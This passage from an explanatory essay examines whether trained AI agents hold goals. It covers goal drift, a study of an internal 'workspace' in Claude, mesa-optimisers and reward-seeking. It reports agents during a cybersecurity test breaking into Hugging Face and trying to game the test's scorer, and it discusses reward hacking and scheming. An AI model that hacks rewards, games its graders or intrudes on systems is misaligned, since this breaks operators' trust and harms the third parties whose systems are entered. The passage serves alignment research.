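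The documents had already made the model somewhat more misaligned before the reward training, mainly on one test, but the two groups still differed when the researchers excluded that test. Documents could influence what the model learned from cheating when they introduced a new link, for example between reward hacking and a particular ethical view, but they did not remove the existing link between cheating and bad character. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what else will change when training rewards that behaviour.

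### Where a purpose can last

An agent that works on a task for hours needs something to keep it on that task, and a language model can store it in three places. The weights hold dispositions, such as a habit of checking results or a tendency to cheat. They are the same for every task, so they can't by themselves determine which bug the agent should fix. The cached activations of earlier tokens, which the model looks up through attention, can hold a processed version of the instruction. The written text holds the instruction itself and any notes the agent has made.

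These stores fail in different ways. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a program without changing its output. After several hours the text is too long, so the agent replaces the early part with a summary. This removes the original instruction and the cached activations for its tokens. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the condition about the output, the chance that it survives 20 summaries is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it is lost, the agent would continue to speed up the program, perhaps very competently, but without the requirement to keep the output the same.

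Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. It could happen even while the instruction is still in the text, if the agent attends to it less as other text accumulates, or if a disposition in the agent's weights has more influence. An experimenter could separate these causes by changing only the text or only the weights. If repeating the instruction restores the behaviour, the agent had lost access to its goal. If the agent can state the instruction correctly but still departs from it, a competing disposition is more likely.

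A model's activations and its written reasoning can also take over from each other in storing information. In the grid-world experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, the map became harder to decode from the activations after the model had reasoned in writing, perhaps because the model could then rely on its written conclusion.

### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a group of internal states through which a stored purpose could influence reasoning. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from a theory in neuroscience that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, where many processes in the brain can use it. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Claude, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

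Their method finds a direction in the activations for each token the model could say. Let *h*_ℓ,t be the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, and let *h*_final,t′ be those at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The researchers calculated

*J*_ℓ = E[ ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t ],

which is the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the last layer, over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. Combining *J*_ℓ with the weights that turn the last layer into word scores gives one direction per token. Because of the averaging, a direction for "spider" represents a general readiness to say "spider" at some point, whatever the current text is about. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

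Researchers can test whether a model reasons with a word's direction by replacing it with another word's direction. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" is active in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts that also involved an unspoken step, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, turning "the coming fight" into "the morning light".

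The researchers checked whether other directions would have worked as well. They built a representation of the unspoken step by averaging activations, without using the directions for words, and split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part held only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, or 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading into the workspace.

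Many tasks don't depend on the workspace. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace after the model read a Spanish passage, it named a French author instead of a Spanish one but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude could still hold a normal conversation when the researchers blocked the workspace, but it lost its more complex reasoning. An agent could therefore keep writing fluently after losing a representation that its reasoning needs.

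Two of the experiments are relevant to how a model holds a purpose. In one, the researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, and its representation of "orange" was active as it wrote "crookedly". In the other, they added the direction for "lightning" to the activations of a user's message, then asked the model whether it had detected an implanted thought. In most trials of this kind, the model named the implanted concept, but only when its answer called for it. Since the word wasn't in the text, the cached activations must have carried it. Both experiments used short exchanges, so they don't show that a purpose would last through hours of work.

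The study also links the workspace to dispositions in the weights. Compared with its base model, a fully trained Claude has reactions such as concern for safety active while it is still reading the user's message. This comparison covers all training after pretraining, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reward. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" had become active in the relevant situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

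Anthropic sees the method as a way to audit a model's unspoken reasoning. In alignment tests, words such as "leverage" and "fake" were sometimes active although the model's output contained nothing similar. The method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and an active word doesn't show the model's attitude to it. The swaps help with this only when researchers have a definite prediction to test. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that Anthropic changed its report before publication, partly in response to their questions.

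### Inferring a motive from transcripts

An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish an agent's purpose from text alone. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reported OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI. According to the text reposted by beSpacific (2026), they spent six days there and focused on 7 to 13 July.

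The investigators concluded instead that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. This fits the investigators' conclusion, because agents that only wanted solutions would have had less reason to study the scorer. However, the evidence has a serious weakness, because 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, and even a genuine chain of thought can misstate why a model acted.

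"Stealing solutions" and "understanding the scorer" could also both be ways to get a higher score. A version of the devaluation test could help tell these motives apart. In a sealed copy of the environment, researchers could give the agents the solutions and see whether they still investigated the scorer. They could also tell the agents that nobody would score the test. If the agents carried on anyway, they would be acting from habit or for some reason other than the score.

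Internal measurements could add evidence that the transcripts lack. OpenAI could recompute an agent's activations from any genuine transcript, even if nobody recorded them, but a spoofed transcript would yield activations for text the agent may never have processed. Researchers could then use the workspace directions or natural language autoencoders to see what an agent represented just before a decision, including whether it represented its actions as forbidden. To find out whether that state affected the decision, they would have to change it and let the agent choose again in the sealed copy.

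The Decoder reports that METR has since called on companies to investigate serious incidents this way, asking which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. About 1,200 agents were involved in July, so the answers may differ between them.

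## Whether trained agents contain an optimiser with its own objective

Asking what motive lies behind an agent's behaviour assumes that the agent has an aim. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described the clearest form such an aim could take. They call a system an optimiser if it searches a space of options, such as possible plans, for those that score well by an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for weights that score well by a loss or a reward. If training produces a network that also searches by an objective of its own, that network is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

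A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so. The definition therefore depends on what happens inside a system, whereas Dennett's account considers only how well a goal predicts behaviour. A perfect lookup table for chess isn't an optimiser, even though it behaves like one. Hubinger and colleagues note that any behaviour fits some objective, even if only the objective of behaving in exactly that way.

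### Why training might produce one

Training can prepare a response to every situation in advance, or it can produce a network that works out a response when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues argue that working it out becomes more worthwhile as situations become more varied. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can do *P* bits of work, and there are *N* kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of search uses up *f*(*x*) bits of training. Training has to spread its remaining work over all *N* situations, but the network can apply its whole search to the one it is in. Each situation therefore gets

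(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits. The table shows the best choice of *x* if *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*².

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search by the network | Total bits per situation | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

This model assumes that nothing learned for one kind of situation helps with another. If a few rules of thumb cover most situations, search helps much less. Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks of their time to be collections of well-tuned heuristics, but thought that a network that played chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search. The Leela chess network partly supports this, since it looks ahead, but there is only limited evidence that it compares alternative lines of play.

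A search procedure is a compact way to store a complicated policy. Listing every turn through one long maze takes many instructions, while a short program can find a path through any maze. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might produce the general program. But a compact rule needn't contain an objective. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" works in many mazes without representing the exit. Search also takes time, so a network that must answer within a fixed number of layers benefits more from precomputed answers. Hubinger and colleagues accept that limits on running time make learned search less likely, but they expect memory to help, because it lets a network spread a search over several steps.

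Gradient descent also has to reach the search procedure through small improvements. An incomplete tree search may be no more useful than none, in which case training would not tend to complete it. This did not prevent the Sokoban network from learning a search procedure. A kernel that extends a path by one square can be useful before the network can choose between paths, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that the kernels for extending paths and those for competition between paths emerged in distinct phases. Gradient descent might still fail to find a search procedure whose parts are useless separately.

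If a network does contain an optimiser, training may give it the wrong objective. As the CoinRun agents showed, training can't favour one of two objectives that always earn the same reward. The wrong objective may also be easier to use. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see a reason not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than just avoiding pain.

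Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most learned optimisers would have the wrong objective, since many objectives agree with the intended one in training but few agree with it everywhere. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a Redwood Research post, objects to a similar argument, saying that counting possibilities proves nothing unless we know which ones a neural network is likely to learn. The objection is sound, because even when training doesn't determine the objective, it doesn't follow that the wrong one is more likely. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, which they say needs further work.

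### Is the Sokoban network an optimiser?

The Sokoban network is the strongest candidate so far. In *Pacing outside the box*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, called it a mesa-optimiser on the basis of its behaviour. The agent often walks in circles before it starts on a level. When the researchers had it wait at the start, 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappeared, which suggests it had been using them to gain time for computation. On levels it could solve only after waiting, it took much longer than before to place the first three boxes. Without the wait, it seems to place the easy boxes quickly and block the last one. A commenter asked whether the network used the extra time for search or only to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would.

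Taufeeque and colleagues answered much of this question by tracing how the network extends, rejects and chooses paths. They found counterparts in the network of four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of where actions lead, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing between plans. They conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. In their account, the strength of the path activations serves as the value. It differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step, and the network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects first.

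The network does search, in a reasonable sense of the word, but it is less clear that activation strength is an objective. A chess program's evaluation function gives a position the same score however the program came to consider it, whereas the strength of a path depends partly on how the network built it. When the researchers got the network to choose the longer of two paths, that path won because the kernels for straight paths delivered more activation along it. On another level, with two equally good paths, stronger connections for "down" than for "right" broke the tie. If activation strength is the objective, then going straight and moving down are part of that objective for their own sake. This comes close to counting whatever the network does as its objective, but the claim still has some content, because the activations also reflect whether a route reaches a target and avoids walls,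 which predicts the network's choices on new levels.

The critic is another candidate, since training adjusted it to estimate future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would let it account for the penalty for each step. But the agent doesn't use the critic's output to choose its moves.

A programmer can make a chess program play to lose without changing its search. Researchers could try something similar with the Sokoban network by changing the kernels that start paths at targets so that they start paths at some other object, while leaving alone the kernels that extend and compare paths. If the agent then pushed boxes to the new object, its destination would be separable from its search. Its preferences between routes probably aren't separable, because they come from the kernels that do the searching. The network is therefore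 a learned search procedure with a fixed kind of destination, and it counts as an optimiser only if an objective implicit in the search is enough, which it isn't under the definition.

The network's training and design also met conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned search. It trained on 900,000 different levels, has a memory, and applies the same kernels to every square, which keeps its solution compact. The four other networks that developed similar mechanisms had the same design. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer, or a network for another game, might learn a different algorithm. Their result shows that reward training can produce a search that nobody programmed, but not how common this is.

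### Optimising a prediction

Networks trained by prediction may contain a different kind of optimiser, one that improves a model of its input and takes no actions. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to continue sequences of numbers produced by simple artificial systems. In the simplest kind, each list of numbers *s* leads to the next through a fixed table of multipliers, which the transformer has to infer. The researchers proposed that it fits its own table Φ while it reads, by reducing the error

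*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*s*_next − Φ*s*‖²,

summed over the pairs of neighbouring items so far. Φ would exist only in the activations, and the network's weights would not change.

For the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, Φ is a single number that multiplies each term to predict the next. If Φ starts at 0, the first step of gradient descent multiplies each term by its successor, adds the products to get 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and multiplies that sum by the step size. With a step size of 0.4, Φ becomes 0.25, and the predicted next number is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. The best fit is Φ = 0.5, which predicts 0.125. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of simplified attention can carry out such a step exactly if each token also contains the one before it. Stacking these layers is not the same as taking more steps. In a second construction, the earlier layers rescale the data. Here they would in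 effect divide 0.625 by the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so that a single step gives Φ = 0.5.

The proofs show what a transformer could do, so the researchers looked for signs of this mechanism in trained ones. After the first layer of a standard transformer with seven attention layers, a linear probe could read the previous token almost perfectly from the activations at the current one, but earlier tokens were much harder to read. When the sequences showed only part of the underlying system, so that good predictions needed a longer history, the probe could read several earlier tokens. The theory predicts this, but a network could also store neighbouring tokens for some other method of prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude from their wider analysis that the trained networks perform gradient-based optimisation, at least on these artificial tasks.

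The objective is easier to state than in Sokoban because it is a formula for prediction error, but the layer in the proof never calculates *L*. It computes individual errors and uses them to change the prediction, so the objective is again implicit in the procedure. This objective closely resembles the training objective, which was to predict the next item. Taufeeque and colleagues exclude the network from their claim about agents because it has nothing to bring about in the world. The result therefore supports the idea that training can install an optimisation algorithm, but it has little bearing on whether agents acquire goals.

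### Many influences instead of one aim

An agent can behave competently without having any single objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, TurnTrout argues that reward shapes an agent's computations without becoming its aim. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training tends to strengthen the rules about rubbish that led the robot to do this. It does not strengthen computations about the button, because the robot did not act on any. The robot may finish training with many rules about rubbish, each active in its own circumstances, and no state that ranks outcomes in general. The essay originally said that policy-gradient updates always reinforce the computations that came before the reward, but TurnTrout later corrected this.

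Training selects agents for earning high reward, but TurnTrout argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, seeking the goal earns as much reward as seeking reward itself. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make this their main aim. The argument refutes the claim that reward must become an agent's aim, but not the claim that it sometimes does.

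*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern and TurnTrout disagree partly about which algorithms matter. TurnTrout's argument is about training that adjusts a policy directly. But if designers build an agent that predicts reward and searches for the actions with the highest prediction, predicted reward is its objective by design.

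TurnTrout's argument is harder to apply to language models, because they are trained on text about reward and grading before their reward training starts. If a model reasons about what a grader will accept, and this earns a higher score, the update can strengthen that reasoning. TurnTrout describes the same process in people, where someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward. But the essay doesn't analyse how pretraining changes an agent's starting point.

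A model that cheats on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its program may be pursuing a passed test rather than the reward itself, so the cheating doesn't show that the model is optimising for reward. A reply to *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that the evidence counts against pure reward optimisers but supports the idea that reward training could make capable models at least partly "fitness-seekers". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this term for systems that seek influence through deployment, or something close to the cause of that influence, such as reward. It distinguishes them from schemers, which want that influence as a means to something else, and from kludges, which are collections of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

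The agent TurnTrout describes resembles a kludge of context-dependent patterns. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that people argue for reward-seeking, for such patterns and for arbitrary long-term goals for the same reason, which is that each would produce behaviour that training rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the best versions of all three would motivate the same behaviour. High scores in training therefore can't show which of them an agent has.

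### Observations that would separate the views

Researchers can learn more by creating situations in which the accounts predict different choices.

| Experiment | One internal objective | Many influences | Reward as the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate two things that always occurred together in training | The agent ranks them the same way in every setting | The ranking depends on the setting | The agent picks whichever it expects to earn reward |
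| Edit the state that seems to specify the aim | The agent changes course in every setting | It changes course only in some settings | It changes course only if the edit affects what it expects to be rewarded |
| Offer reward without the task, or the task without reward | The agent picks whichever serves its objective | The choice depends on the cues present | The agent picks the reward |

Existing experiments best support the view that many influences guide an agent's actions, at least in small agents. The cheese and the top-right corner seem to affect the maze network through partly separate mechanisms, and the chess network's preference for safe positions can override a winning line it has already found. But this view can overlap with the view that agents contain an optimiser. Each kernel in the Sokoban network is a simple local rule that reward has strengthened, as TurnTrout would expect,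 and together the kernels carry out a search.

A single objective can also have several parts. An agent that weighs cheese against walking distance will sometimes leave the cheese, just as an agent with two competing habits might. But if the agent has a single objective and prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, it should also prefer the first to the third, even when the surroundings change, as long as the costs stay the same. Inconsistent choices would be evidence against a single objective, but consistent choices wouldn't prove there is one, because a lookup table can also be consistent. To show that an agent is an optimiser by the 2019 definition, researchers would have to find the state that scores its options, change the score of one option, and see the agent choose differently while its search and its model of the world stay the same.

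A language model offered a choice between the task and the reward may recognise the offer as a test and turn down the reward because it expects graders to approve. It would then appear to care about the task when it was seeking a good grade. Researchers would need to check what the model represents about the grader before they could interpret its choice.
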